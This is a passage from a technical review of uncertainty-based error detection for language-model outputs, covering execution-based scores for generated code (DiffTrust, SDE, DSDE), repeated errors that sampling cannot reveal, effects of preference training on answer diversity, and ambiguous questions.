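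Valentin and colleagues say that their method never produces false positives. This is true for tasks if each input has only one right result, but not for individual programs. If nine of ten samples are right and one is wrong, the method correctly reports that the model sometimes fails at the task, but a user who received one of the nine right programs would still see a warning.

They tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, sampling ten programs per task at temperature 0.6 and running them on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs. Incoherence was above zero for 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors and 66% of those on HumanEval. For tasks with zero incoherence, the average error was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. The detection rate on HumanEval was 92% for Llama 3.1 8B but only 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet, whose samples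 rarely differed.

The next table shows how the detection rate for GPT-4o changed with the settings.

| Setting | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 programs | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10 programs | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 50 programs | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 100 inputs | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 inputs | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Generating 50 programs instead of 10 raised the rate by about 0.1 and took five times as much computation. Using 100 times as many inputs raised it by only 0.06.

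### Execution signatures and graded distance

He and colleagues, a team that includes Sharma and David, sample ten programs at temperature 0.6 and run each of them on the same ten inputs. The list of results is the program's execution signature, and programs with identical signatures form a group. The distance *d_ij* between groups *i* and *j* is the average, over the inputs, of these values:

| Results of the two programs on an input | Value |
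|---|---|
| Same output | 0 |
| Different outputs | 1 |
| One program crashes | 1 |
| Both crash with different errors | 0.8 |
| Both crash with the same error | 0.6 |

The last row can make the distance jump when a single result changes. Two programs that crash in the same way on nine inputs and agree on the tenth have identical signatures, so they share a group and their distance is 0. If they disagree on the tenth, the distance is (9 × 0.6 + 1)/10 = 0.64. The jump could matter in practice because 20% to 27% of the runs crashed. However, learning the crash values from data instead of fixing them changed the AUROC by at most about 0.01.

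With *p_i* for the share of samples in group *i*, and *c*\* for the group of the first sample, which the user would see, the two scores are:

$$\text{SDE}=\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}\qquad\qquad \text{DSDE}=\sum_{i\neq c^*}p_i\,d_{c^*i}$$

SDE stands for semantic distance entropy, and DSDE for dominant semantic distance entropy. He et al. illustrate both measures with two LiveCodeBench tasks. In each task, the ten samples split into a group of eight and a group of two.

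| | Replace digits | Pour water |
|---|---|---|
| Group of the first program | 8 samples | 2 samples |
| Distance between the groups | 0.1 | 1 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SDE | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| Share of samples unlike the first | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| DSDE | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| First program | Right | Wrong |

They attribute the difference in correctness to the distance between the groups. But the tasks also differ in which group the first program belongs to. The share of samples that behave differently from that program is 0.2 in one task and 0.8 in the other, and this share separates the tasks without graded distances.

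### SDE and DSDE are VR and VRO

SDE adds up each pair of groups once, while Rao's *Q* counts every pair in both orders, so *Q* = 2 × SDE. For *N* samples:

$$\text{VR}=\frac{2N}{N-1}\,\text{SDE}$$

With ten samples, VR is 2.22 times SDE. In the digit task, 16 of the 45 pairs are 0.1 apart, so VR is 1.6/45, or 0.036, and SDE is 0.016. DSDE is the mean distance from all the samples to the first one, so it is VRO with the first sample as the served answer. That sample is also one of the ten, so it contributes a distance of zero. With a fixed number of samples, SDE and VR rank tasks identically, and so do DSDE and VRO.

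The averages are therefore not new, and the change from the scores in *Look Before You Leap* is that the distance between programs is based on their results instead of on embeddings or CodeBLEU.

DiffTrust's published formula already compares programs pairwise with graded distances, although He and colleagues argue that earlier methods lacked this and classify DiffTrust as binary and anchored to the leading behaviour. DiffTrust repeatedly draws two of the sampled programs and an input at random, and records whether the results differ. The expected value is Rao's *Q*, with the share of inputs on which two programs differ as the distance between them. If crashes count as ordinary results, this is exactly twice SDE. The measure is graded because two programs that differ on one input in ten contribute a tenth as much as two that always differ.

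Graded comparisons of program text are older still. HonestCoder, from *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (2024), uses embeddings, data flow and short token sequences to measure how similar the sampled programs are, and shows none if the similarity is too low. He et al. list HonestCoder as binary too. Unlike DiffTrust, SDE assigns partial values to crashes and compares every pair of programs on every input, which removes the randomness of drawing pairs. DSDE also measures behavioural distance from the program that the user sees.

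### Results on LiveCodeBench

The next table shows how well each score separated first programs that passed every test from those that failed. Here, semantic entropy uses a language model to judge whether two programs are equivalent.

| Model | Right at first attempt | DSDE | SDE | DiffTrust | HonestCoder | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.844 | 0.827 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.605 |
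| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.534 | 0.646 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.688 | 0.668 | 0.639 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.606 | 0.739 | 0.687 |

SDE and HonestCoder both measure how much the samples differ, but SDE compares their results and HonestCoder compares their code. The gap between the two methods ranges from 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.18 for the GPT models. This gap is the closest this comparison comes to a test of the distance function alone.

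The results in the table call for caution. The large gap between DiffTrust and SDE is hard to explain because their formulas are so similar. The crash values are unlikely to be the cause, since changing them had little effect, and DiffTrust used 1,000 inputs while SDE used ten. Also, if He and colleagues ran DiffTrust as their classification describes it, they tested something other than the published measure.

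The results for the two GPT models are also suspiciously alike. HonestCoder has the same AUROC to three decimals for both, overall and on the easy, medium and hard problems separately. This is very unlikely to happen by chance for models with success rates of 31% and 49%, so some of their figures may come from the same programs.

Part of DSDE's AUROC comes from telling easy problems from hard ones. For GPT-4o mini, its AUROC is 0.796 on easy problems, 0.752 on medium ones and 0.829 on hard ones, all below the 0.844 for the whole set. For Claude Opus 4.5, its AUROC on easy problems is 0.482, but the model solved 95% of them, which leaves few errors to rank.

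### Most of the gain comes from running the programs

In their test of time limits, He and colleagues also report a score, "SE", that they don't define. It is apparently the plain entropy of the groups with identical signatures. It can't be the semantic entropy from the main comparison, because its AUROC is much higher and changes with the time allowed for running a program. If SE is the plain entropy, the figures for GPT-4o mini show what each change contributes.

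| Score | Programs count as the same if | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | A language model judges them equivalent | 0.607 |
| "SE" | All their results match | 0.824 |
| SDE | Graded by the share of matching results | 0.826 |
| DSDE | Graded, compared with the first program | 0.844 |

Running the programs adds 0.217 to the AUROC, comparing with the first program adds 0.018, and grading the distances adds 0.002. The last two gains may be within the noise of the experiment. Changing the time limit from 0.2 seconds to 0.1 or 0.3 lowered the AUROC of DSDE to 0.819 and 0.821 respectively, even though fewer than 2% of problems had a program that timed out.

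It makes sense that grading contributes little here, because a program that fails one test in ten counts as wrong just like one that fails all ten. Grading is more useful for predicting the share of tests a program passes. The Pearson correlation with that share is −0.543 for "SE", −0.589 for SDE and −0.624 for DSDE. In each of two other tasks, the first program was wrong and six of the ten samples behaved differently from it. The first program at a distance of 0.3 from those six samples passed two-thirds of the tests, and the one at a distance of 1 passed none.

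Ren and colleagues avoid the mean because it can hide how the samples divide into groups. Their method, Code-MUE, applies the formula behind kernel language entropy to the table of behavioural similarities. With 100 programs per task, its rank correlation with correctness was as strong as −0.98, and its AUROC exceeded 0.85 on several benchmarks. But that AUROC treats a task as solved if any of the 100 programs passes, so it measures whether the model can ever solve the task. The study's four baselines don't include mean behavioural agreement, so it is unclear whether the entropy improves on VR computed with the same distance.

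### Temperature, cost and harder tasks

On LiveCodeBench, DSDE's AUROC for GPT-4o mini rose with temperature, from 0.779 at 0.2 to 0.844 at 0.6 and 0.853 at 0.8. At 0.2, DSDE only matched SDE, probably because the programs differed too little for the choice of reference to matter. For the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SDE did slightly better than DSDE, with an AUROC of 0.778 against 0.769. He and colleagues suggest that the first sample is sometimes unrepresentative of what the model usually writes.

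With only three programs and three inputs, DSDE had an AUROC of 0.783. He et al. describe this as 93% of the full result, 0.844, but guessing already gives 0.5. Measured as improvement over guessing, the small version keeps 82% of the full result (0.283 of 0.344).

| Method | Inputs | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| DSDE, three programs | 3 | 2 |
| DSDE, ten programs | 10 | 5.7 |
| HonestCoder | none | 11 |
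| Semantic entropy | none | 13 |
| DiffTrust | 1,000 | 27 |

Sampling takes up about three seconds of each time in the last four rows. Most of the time saved compared with DiffTrust comes from running ten inputs instead of 1,000, and Valentin and colleagues had found that DiffTrust performs almost as well with 100.

DSDE's AUROC of 0.844 on LiveCodeBench also depends on test inputs that users often lack. As in the DiffTrust experiments, the program made its random inputs by altering the benchmark's test inputs. When it generated them from the task description and the function's argument types instead, DSDE's AUROC fell to 0.787 on LiveCodeBench and from 0.752 to 0.711 on MBPP. Across the Python, Java and C++ versions of HumanEval, it fell by between 0.014 and 0.081.

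DSDE's weakest result was an AUROC of 0.668 on BigCodeBench, about the same as HonestCoder's on LiveCodeBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. BigCodeBench tasks involve many software libraries and often accept a range of outputs. For this benchmark, He et al. grouped programs by which of the task's requirements they met instead of requiring identical results.

### Combining results with plans and token probabilities

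*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) proposes three scores for generated code, each for a different property of programs:

- **Token entropy.** A single wrong token can break a program, so the score averages the entropy of the five most uncertain tokens and ignores the rest. It needs only one answer.
- **Plans.** The model writes ten solution plans in plain language, and the score is their mean pairwise distance by a version of ROUGE-L. This is VR applied to plans instead of programs.
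- **Generated tests.** The model writes ten tests with expected results, and the score is the share that its own program fails.

The generated tests resemble VRO because the expected result in each test is another model prediction of what the program should return. The score is how often the served program returns something different.

The researchers tested five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on three coding benchmarks: HumanEval, MBPP and two sets of problems from APPS. The table gives the average AUROC over the models. VR uses CodeBLEU here, and symbolic grouping is Sharma and David's method.

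| Score | APPS, introductory | HumanEval | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR with CodeBLEU | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Symbolic grouping | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Plans | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Generated tests | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| All three new scores | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The paper's main result is an increase from 0.696 for the best older method to 0.776 for the combination. The 0.696 figure uses the best baseline for each model separately, so the gain over any single baseline is larger. Generated tests alone reach 0.752, which accounts for about 70% of the improvement.

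Comparing behaviour doesn't always work better than comparing text. In these results, VR with CodeBLEU had a higher average AUROC than symbolic grouping for all five models. The two methods scored about the same on the short functions of HumanEval but differed widely on APPS, probably because the search times out more often on harder programs and then counts two different programs as equal. The results don't cover DSDE or any other score that compares sampled programs by running them on shared inputs.

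For Qwen3 14B, token entropy, a single-pass score, matched the best baseline, VR with CodeBLEU, at 0.728 and took 2.3 seconds per problem instead of 7.1. For two other models, it came within 0.004 of the best baseline or slightly beat it, but for the remaining two it scored 0.10 lower.

### Using uncertainty to rewrite code

A system could respond to a high score by asking the model for another program. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tried this with three small models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a small neural network that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether its samples would have high semantic entropy. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system generated new programs until the estimate fell below it, up to five attempts. For comparison, another version generated new programs until one passed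 the tests.

The next table shows the change in the number of problems solved, out of 31 on HumanEval and 155 on BigCodeBench.

| Model | HumanEval, by uncertainty | HumanEval, by tests | BigCodeBench, by uncertainty | BigCodeBench, by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −3 | +2 | −5 | +15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | −1 | +2 | −6 | +12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | −1 | +8 | +9 | +31 |

Regenerating programs based on uncertainty did not reliably help, and it made results worse in five of six cases. Rakasi and colleagues call such uncertainty signals "actively harmful", which is too strong for losses of one problem in 31 and a net loss of seven problems out of 558 over all six cases.

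Replacing the programs that a score flags as doubtful helps only if the replacements are right more often than the originals. There is little reason to expect this, because the replacements come from the same model and prompt, with more randomness than the original greedy answers. The probe was also a weak detector, as its scores had correlations of only −0.20 to −0.48 with correctness on HumanEval.

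Using tests to decide when to regenerate was almost certain to work, because the system stopped when a program passed the same tests that decided whether the problem counted as solved. The study's highest correlation, 0.84, has the same problem, because it is for a score that measures the share of samples that pass the tests. Neither result shows what would happen with incomplete tests or none. The study's five measures did not include VR, SDE or DSDE, which might trigger fewer unnecessary rewrites but wouldn't improve the replacements.

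### Where running programs falls short

**Inputs can miss the fault.** If two programs differ on 1% of inputs, ten random inputs all miss the difference about 90% of the time. A wrong program can then look reliable, which *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) calls an overconfident failure. Valentin and colleagues calculate how many random draws, each of two programs and an input, are needed to detect a given level of incoherence. At a level of 1%, 299 draws give a 95% chance of detecting it. Well-chosen inputs can reduce the number. In Code-MUE, half the inputs are boundary values such as zero, −1 and the empty list, and a language model writes the other half as typical examples. An input where a number equals the limit would expose the `<=` fault from the start of this section, but a generic list of boundary values might not include one.

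**Inputs can also be invalid.** The digit task is to replace every digit of a number with the number's largest digit, so 523 becomes 555. Two of the ten programs crashed on negative numbers. The other eight treated the minus sign as a digit and would turn −12 into 222. This disagreement doesn't show whether the programs are correct on positive numbers, where all ten may be right.

**A task can have several valid outputs.** If a function may return any shortest route between two towns, two correct programs can return different routes. Different results then no longer guarantee that one program is wrong, and every score based on matching results will overstate the uncertainty. Grouping programs by the requirements they meet, as on BigCodeBench, avoids this problem, but it means turning the task description into checks.

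It isn't obvious how to compare two programs that both exceed the time limit. In the method of He and colleagues, ten programs that time out on every input have identical signatures and an uncertainty of zero. Ren and colleagues count matching timeouts as disagreement, since one program may be stuck in an endless loop while the other is just slow. Under that rule, ten correct programs that are too slow to finish would have high uncertainty.

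**Running generated code can be unsafe, slow or hard to set up.** Programs may delete files, send messages or change a database, so they need an isolated environment. Code-MUE runs each program in a separate process, blocks commands that would end the process, and stops after five seconds per input. Testing ten programs on ten inputs takes 100 runs, which is quick for a sorting function but would take 100 hours for a simulation that runs for an hour. *Code Is More Than Text* leaves out generated tests for C++, Java, Go and JavaScript because a uniform environment for all four was too complex to build. Token entropy, which doesn't require running the code, had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.69 there.

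## Errors that every sample repeats, and differences that are not errors

When all the samples and the served answer repeat the same error, as with Gemma 2's wrong summary, VR and VRO are zero for any distance function that ignores wording. Correct answers that all the samples agree on also score zero, so neither score can rank the repeated errors above them.

This sets a ceiling on the AUROC. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers whose samples all agree, and *b* the share of right answers whose samples all agree. Suppose the distance function is otherwise perfect, so that every other wrong answer scores above every right one. The repeated errors tie with the right answers whose samples agree and rank below the rest, so:

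$$\text{AUROC}_{\max}=(1-a)+\frac{ab}{2}$$

If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.8, the ceiling is 0.82. A better distance function can bring a score closer to the ceiling but can't raise the ceiling itself. Drawing more samples, changing the temperature or retraining the model can raise the ceiling, because these change *a* and *b*.

### How often samples repeat an error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted repeated errors on trivia and science questions. For each question they took one greedy answer and fifteen samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer repeated if an NLI model classified all sixteen answers as having the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more repeated errors than smaller models.

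The share of repeated errors, *a*, therefore rises with model size. If a small model makes 100 repeated errors and 300 varying ones, and a large model makes 100 of each, *a* rises from 0.25 to 0.5. With *b* at 0.8, the ceiling falls from 0.85 to 0.70. This lower ceiling may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found weaker correlations for GPT-3.5 than for older models, even if GPT-3.5's errors were no more subtle.

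The next table shows the AUROC of several detectors, averaged over four models and two datasets. Tan and colleagues tested repeated errors and varying errors separately, each against correct answers. They trained the probes, which read the model's internal activations, on one dataset and tested them on the other.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
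| Average token log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Model grades its own answer | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe, plus a probe on a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy has the highest AUROC on varying errors and the lowest on repeated ones. When a test contains only repeated errors, *a* is 1 and the ceiling is *b*/2, so semantic entropy's 0.46 is close to the ceiling. Token probabilities also do much worse on repeated errors than on varying ones, because a model tends to assign high probability to the words of an answer that it keeps repeating.

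The number of repeated errors depends on the sampling settings. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. Five samples all contain the error 59% of the time, and fifteen all contain it 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, and fifteen samples all contain it 83% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as repeated would probably not appear in every sample at temperature 1.

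*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) gives a stricter count. When Llama 3 8B answered SQuAD questions incorrectly, its ten samples were identical about 12% of the time. If these were its only repeated errors, the ceiling would be between 0.88 and 0.94.

A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. In *HACK* (2025), 9% to 43% of hallucinations that occurred despite such knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that existing mitigation techniques did little against these confident errors.

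### Programs that keep failing

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* examines four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add stricter tests to the original problems. Scores that compare the text of sampled programs had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63. None of the 17 measures computed during or after generation exceeded 0.70. These measures don't run the programs, so the results don't apply to behavioural distance.

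The researchers also generated 50 programs for each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks. CodeLlama never solved about 90 of the tasks, DeepSeek-Coder about 57, and the other two models 45 to 50 each. These figures, 12% to 24% of the tasks, are not rates of repeated error, because 50 wrong programs may all return different results, which a behavioural score would detect. The DiffTrust experiments give a closer estimate. In them, the programs all agreed on about a third of the tasks with errors.

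Telling the models to write "I don't know" unless they were more than 95% confident didn't reliably help. When OpenCoder was asked to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, it still wrote a program that checked for a sum of two squares.

### Coarse comparisons exaggerate repetition

Some samples that look repeated are only similar. *From Tokens to Semantics* groups answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, with a cut-off between 0.80 and 0.95. Depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of hallucinated answers. If the samples in each group meant the same thing, the 99% figure, for summaries of financial texts, would put the ceiling on detection performance at about 0.5.

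However, a graded score computed from the same embeddings did much better on some datasets. This score is the von Neumann entropy, the formula behind kernel language entropy. The table compares the graded score with the previous one for GPT-5.4.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy, grouped | Von Neumann entropy, graded |
|---|---|---|
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 |
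| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| SQuAD | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 |

On the first two datasets, the samples differed in ways related to errors, but the grouping discarded those differences. A misread digit on a cheque changes the amount but barely moves the embedding. A finer distance could help here, because the samples aren't repeating the error. The benefit depends on the model, though. For GPT-4.1-mini, the graded score had an AUROC of only 0.47 on the financial summaries.

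### How alignment training narrows the answers

A base model has learned only to continue text. To make it a useful assistant, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers and then train it on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for the second stage, uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. This can concentrate probability on a few answers, making repeated samples more alike. Huang and colleagues suspected such an effect but didn't test it.

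Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often repeated answers all fall into one group on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For each question, Liu drew ten samples at temperature 1, usually stopping each after 40 tokens. Two answers went into the same group if the Jaccard coefficient of their two-character sequences was at least 0.4. The table shows the share of 200 questions for which all ten answers formed a single group.

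| Model family | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 1.0% | no public version | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

On all 790 questions, the share for the trained Qwen model was 40%. Training clearly narrowed this model's answers, since its average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 3.6. Liu names DPO as the main cause, but the evidence is weak. In the Zephyr models, the increase from 1.5% to 4.0% is five questions, and both stages of training reduced the average number of groups by about the same amount. The Tulu models show that preference training doesn't have to cause much narrowing.

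Answer length also affects how samples are grouped. In Liu's test of the Qwen model on 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 32% with a 40-token limit to 10% with 100 tokens and 8% with 200.

More varied samples wouldn't necessarily make errors easier to detect. The base Qwen model's ten samples fell into about nine groups on average, so its semantic entropy was close to the maximum on most questions, whether the answers were right or wrong. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* reports that instruction tuning raised OpenCoder's average token confidence in its failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92 but hardly changed how well confidence separated right programs from wrong ones. For DeepSeek-Coder, tuning improved the separation, raising the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.57.

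### The case against finer distances

Liu argues that better ways of comparing samples can't help much, because the samples vary too little. The most direct test used Mistral 7B, which gave ten answers of up to 200 tokens to each of 200 questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.625 using character overlap to match answers and 0.639 using an NLI model, a gain within the margin of error.

This is weak evidence that a lack of variety was the problem. By Liu's main measure, Mistral 7B's answers formed a single group on only 1% of questions, even when the answers were short, so there was plenty of variation to compare. Neither method was designed to compare facts, and the result doesn't rule out that a comparator trained to do so, like Hoche and colleagues' encoder, would help.

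The main measure is itself too coarse to show that the samples agree. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923" share 21 of 25 distinct character pairs, a similarity of 0.84, so Liu's method would put them in the same group. Other comparators give very different rates of repetition for the Qwen model:

- **Embeddings:** 79% of the 790 questions have a single group.
- **Character pairs:** 40% of the same questions, or 28.5% of the first 200.
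- **NLI models of three sizes:** 6% to 9% of the first 200.

Two embedding models tested on Mistral 7B assigned all the sampled answers to a single group on 78% and 92% of 50 questions, but the correlation between their group counts was only 0.03. This low correlation suggests that the counts depend heavily on the embedding model, although Liu takes the high rates as independent confirmation.

The NLI models also failed to detect errors in the Qwen model's answers, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.51. Questions with a single group can't explain this. If 45% of the answers were wrong, as on the full dataset, *a* would be at most 0.2 and the ceiling at least 0.80, even if every question with a single group was an error.

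Another explanation, from Liu, is that NLI models separate answers that make the same main claim but add different details. For example, ten answers about eating watermelon seeds all said that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly, but each elaborated differently. If the Qwen model's wrong answers followed this pattern, its samples would repeat one misconception with different details, and even a perfect distance function wouldn't help detect the error. The test can't distinguish this case from one in which the NLI models missed real disagreements.

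The argument holds for any question on which every sample makes the same false claim, whatever the model or task, but how often this happens has to be measured for each model. Liu tested open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and notes that the findings may not extend to closed models, code or dialogue.

Liu also advises against relying on sampling if more than 5% of questions have a single group. This seems too strict. At 5%, even if a third of all answers were wrong, including every answer to a single-group question, *a* would be 0.15 and the ceiling at least 0.85.

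### Training a model to vary its answers

If training can narrow the range of a model's answers, different training might widen it. Li, Dai and Li tried two methods. One was to fine-tune models on several wordings of the same correct answer. The other was to use DPO to prefer lists that worded a correct answer in different ways over lists that repeated nearly the same wording. The aim was for a model to vary only its wording when it knew a fact, but to vary its meaning when it was guessing, which would expose the guess.

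The table shows the average AUROC of semantic entropy over three models and three sets of questions, and the models' average accuracy on one of the sets, TriviaQA.

| Training | AUROC | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 65% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.736 | 55% |
| Varied wordings | 0.749 | 58% |
| DPO for variety | 0.746 | 66% |
| Varied wordings, then DPO | 0.761 | 58% |

Using both methods raised the AUROC by 0.049, but ordinary fine-tuning accounted for about half of that. It also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, as did training on varied wordings. DPO alone gave the best balance, improving the AUROC by 0.034 without reducing accuracy.

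Training on varied wordings reduced missed errors. With the threshold set so that 80% of right answers pass, the share of hallucinations that passed fell from 34% to 19% on NQ-Open and from 30% to 22% on SQuAD. Li, Dai and Li also report that semantic entropy from a retrained model can predict errors in the original model's answers. A system could therefore serve the original model's answers and use the retrained model only to check them, which would avoid the loss of accuracy.

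### Adding token probabilities

Token probabilities can reveal some repeated errors, because a model may repeat the same wrong year while still giving other years a noticeable probability. On questions where the Qwen model's answers formed a single group, Liu found an AUROC of 0.60 for token entropy, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy. But token entropy's AUROC was 0.66 in half of the TruthfulQA categories and 0.40 in the other half, where the model was more confident when it was wrong.

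*From Tokens to Semantics* describes a score called TopK, which adds the average token entropy of the samples to the variance of their average log-probabilities. Among questions whose samples all fell into a single group, the median score was higher for hallucinated answers than for the others on six of seven datasets. However, depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these hallucinated answers scored below the median for the other answers, compared with about 50% for a score that carries no information about hallucination.

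The paper's "stacked" classifier combines token probabilities with measures of disagreement. One of its versions was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and came within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20 of them. The classifier needs labelled answers from the same kind of task. TopK and CoCoA don't need labels and were competitive, but users would still have to set a threshold.

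GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy part of TopK was zero and only the variance between samples remained. TopK still had an AUROC of 0.72 on finance and law questions. Ten copies of the same text would have essentially the same log-probability, so the samples must have differed at least in wording, although most of them fell into one group based on their embeddings.

Token probabilities can also be badly misleading. In the study of overconfident code, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder solved 6.5% and 8.2% of BigCodeBench tasks, but none of the programs in each model's most confident 10% passed the tests.

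### Checking against a second model

A second model can detect an error that the first one repeats if it doesn't make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error.

Their method gives the first model's answer to a second model and trains a probe on the second model's activations. It then takes a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from a probe on the first model. As the earlier table shows, this raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75 to 0.83, the largest improvement among the remedies with comparable figures.

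The next table shows how the choice of second model affected detection of Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors on science questions. The training and test data came from the same dataset. The probe on Qwen2.5 7B alone had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Probe on second model alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
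| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The small models' probes did worse than the original model's probe, but combining the two still helped, so the models must have had partly different weaknesses. With the large models, nearly all of the benefit came from the second model, so someone who can run a 70-billion-parameter model might do better to ask it the question directly.

The method needs only one pass through the second model instead of a new set of samples. But it needs labelled answers and access to both models' activations, which commercial interfaces don't usually provide.

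### Right answers that differ

Samples can also disagree when none of them is wrong, as in GPT-3.5's summaries of the park fire. Ambiguous questions can have the same effect. *From Tokens to Semantics* gives the example of a question about the size of a criminal jury, for which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because the number varies by jurisdiction.

Suppose a model can correctly state the jury size in each jurisdiction. Asked how many people sit on a jury, with no jurisdiction given, it answers "12" for one jurisdiction half the time and "6" for another the other half. Suppose it has also not reliably learned when a bridge opened, and answers "1932" and "1923" equally often. If the distance between different numbers is 1, the expected VR is 0.5 for both questions, even though both jury sizes can be right and at least one of the years must be wrong.

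Making the distance function more sensitive to numbers raises both scores, so it can help detect the error about the bridge but can also cause a false alarm about the juries. Li, Dai and Li blame this problem for some of their weaker results on NQ-Open, where semantic entropy put different correct answers to the same question into separate groups.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, disagreement still predicted errors to some extent across AmbigQA, a dataset that mixes ambiguous and clear questions, although the ambiguous questions probably added noise. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.4, and the better version of CoCoA had 0.67. CoCoA was the best method on this dataset for all four models.

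This noise may be one reason the study found no temperature that was best everywhere. On AmbigQA, the stacked classifier's average AUROC fell from 0.70 at temperature 0.5 to 0.46 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, it rose from 0.63 to 0.71. A higher temperature may produce answers to more valid interpretations on AmbigQA and reveal more of the model's uncertainty on HotpotQA, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

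### Detecting ambiguity and asking for clarification

*Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for ambiguity in the question before considering the answers. A language model rewrites the question 20 times, and an encoder turns each version into a vector. The vectors should stay close together if the question is clear, but may spread out if it is vague, as in "Who played Spiderman?", as the model interprets it in different ways.

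The score is the logarithm of the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span, after a step that reduces their number of dimensions. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity *c*, leaving out that step, the squared volume is:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & c\\ c & 1\end{pmatrix}=1-c^2$$

The score is 0.04 if the similarity is 0.98, and 0.36 if the similarity is 0.8. It identified ambiguous questions better than asking a language model directly, using token probabilities, or applying semantic entropy to the rewritten questions. AmbigQA was harder than the other dataset, CLAMBER. Because the method relies on general-purpose embeddings, it may also respond to harmless differences in how the rewriting model words a clear question.

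Li, Yu and colleagues recommend asking the user for clarification when a question is ambiguous. The clarification could also show why the samples disagreed. If the user names a jurisdiction and all the new samples are "12", the earlier differences came from the question. If the samples still disagree, the model probably doesn't know the answer. The experiment on questions measured only how well the score finds ambiguity, not how much clarification improves the answers or the detection of errors.

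Clarification doesn't help when a clear question has many right answers. "The Rhine" and "the Elbe" are both correct answers to "Name a German river", but they conflict as answers to "What is Germany's longest river?" A distance function can distinguish these cases only if it takes the question into account.

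## How the choice of correctness test changes the ranking

An AUROC compares uncertainty scores with labels that mark each answer right or wrong. For free text, these labels are usually estimates. In some cases, a program measures how closely the answer resembles a reference, using word overlap or embeddings. In other cases, a second language model, called a judge, decides whether the answer and the reference agree. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of these, 61 used automatic tests to label answers, and only 14 of those 61 checked the test against human verdicts.

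### Right answers that fail and wrong answers that pass

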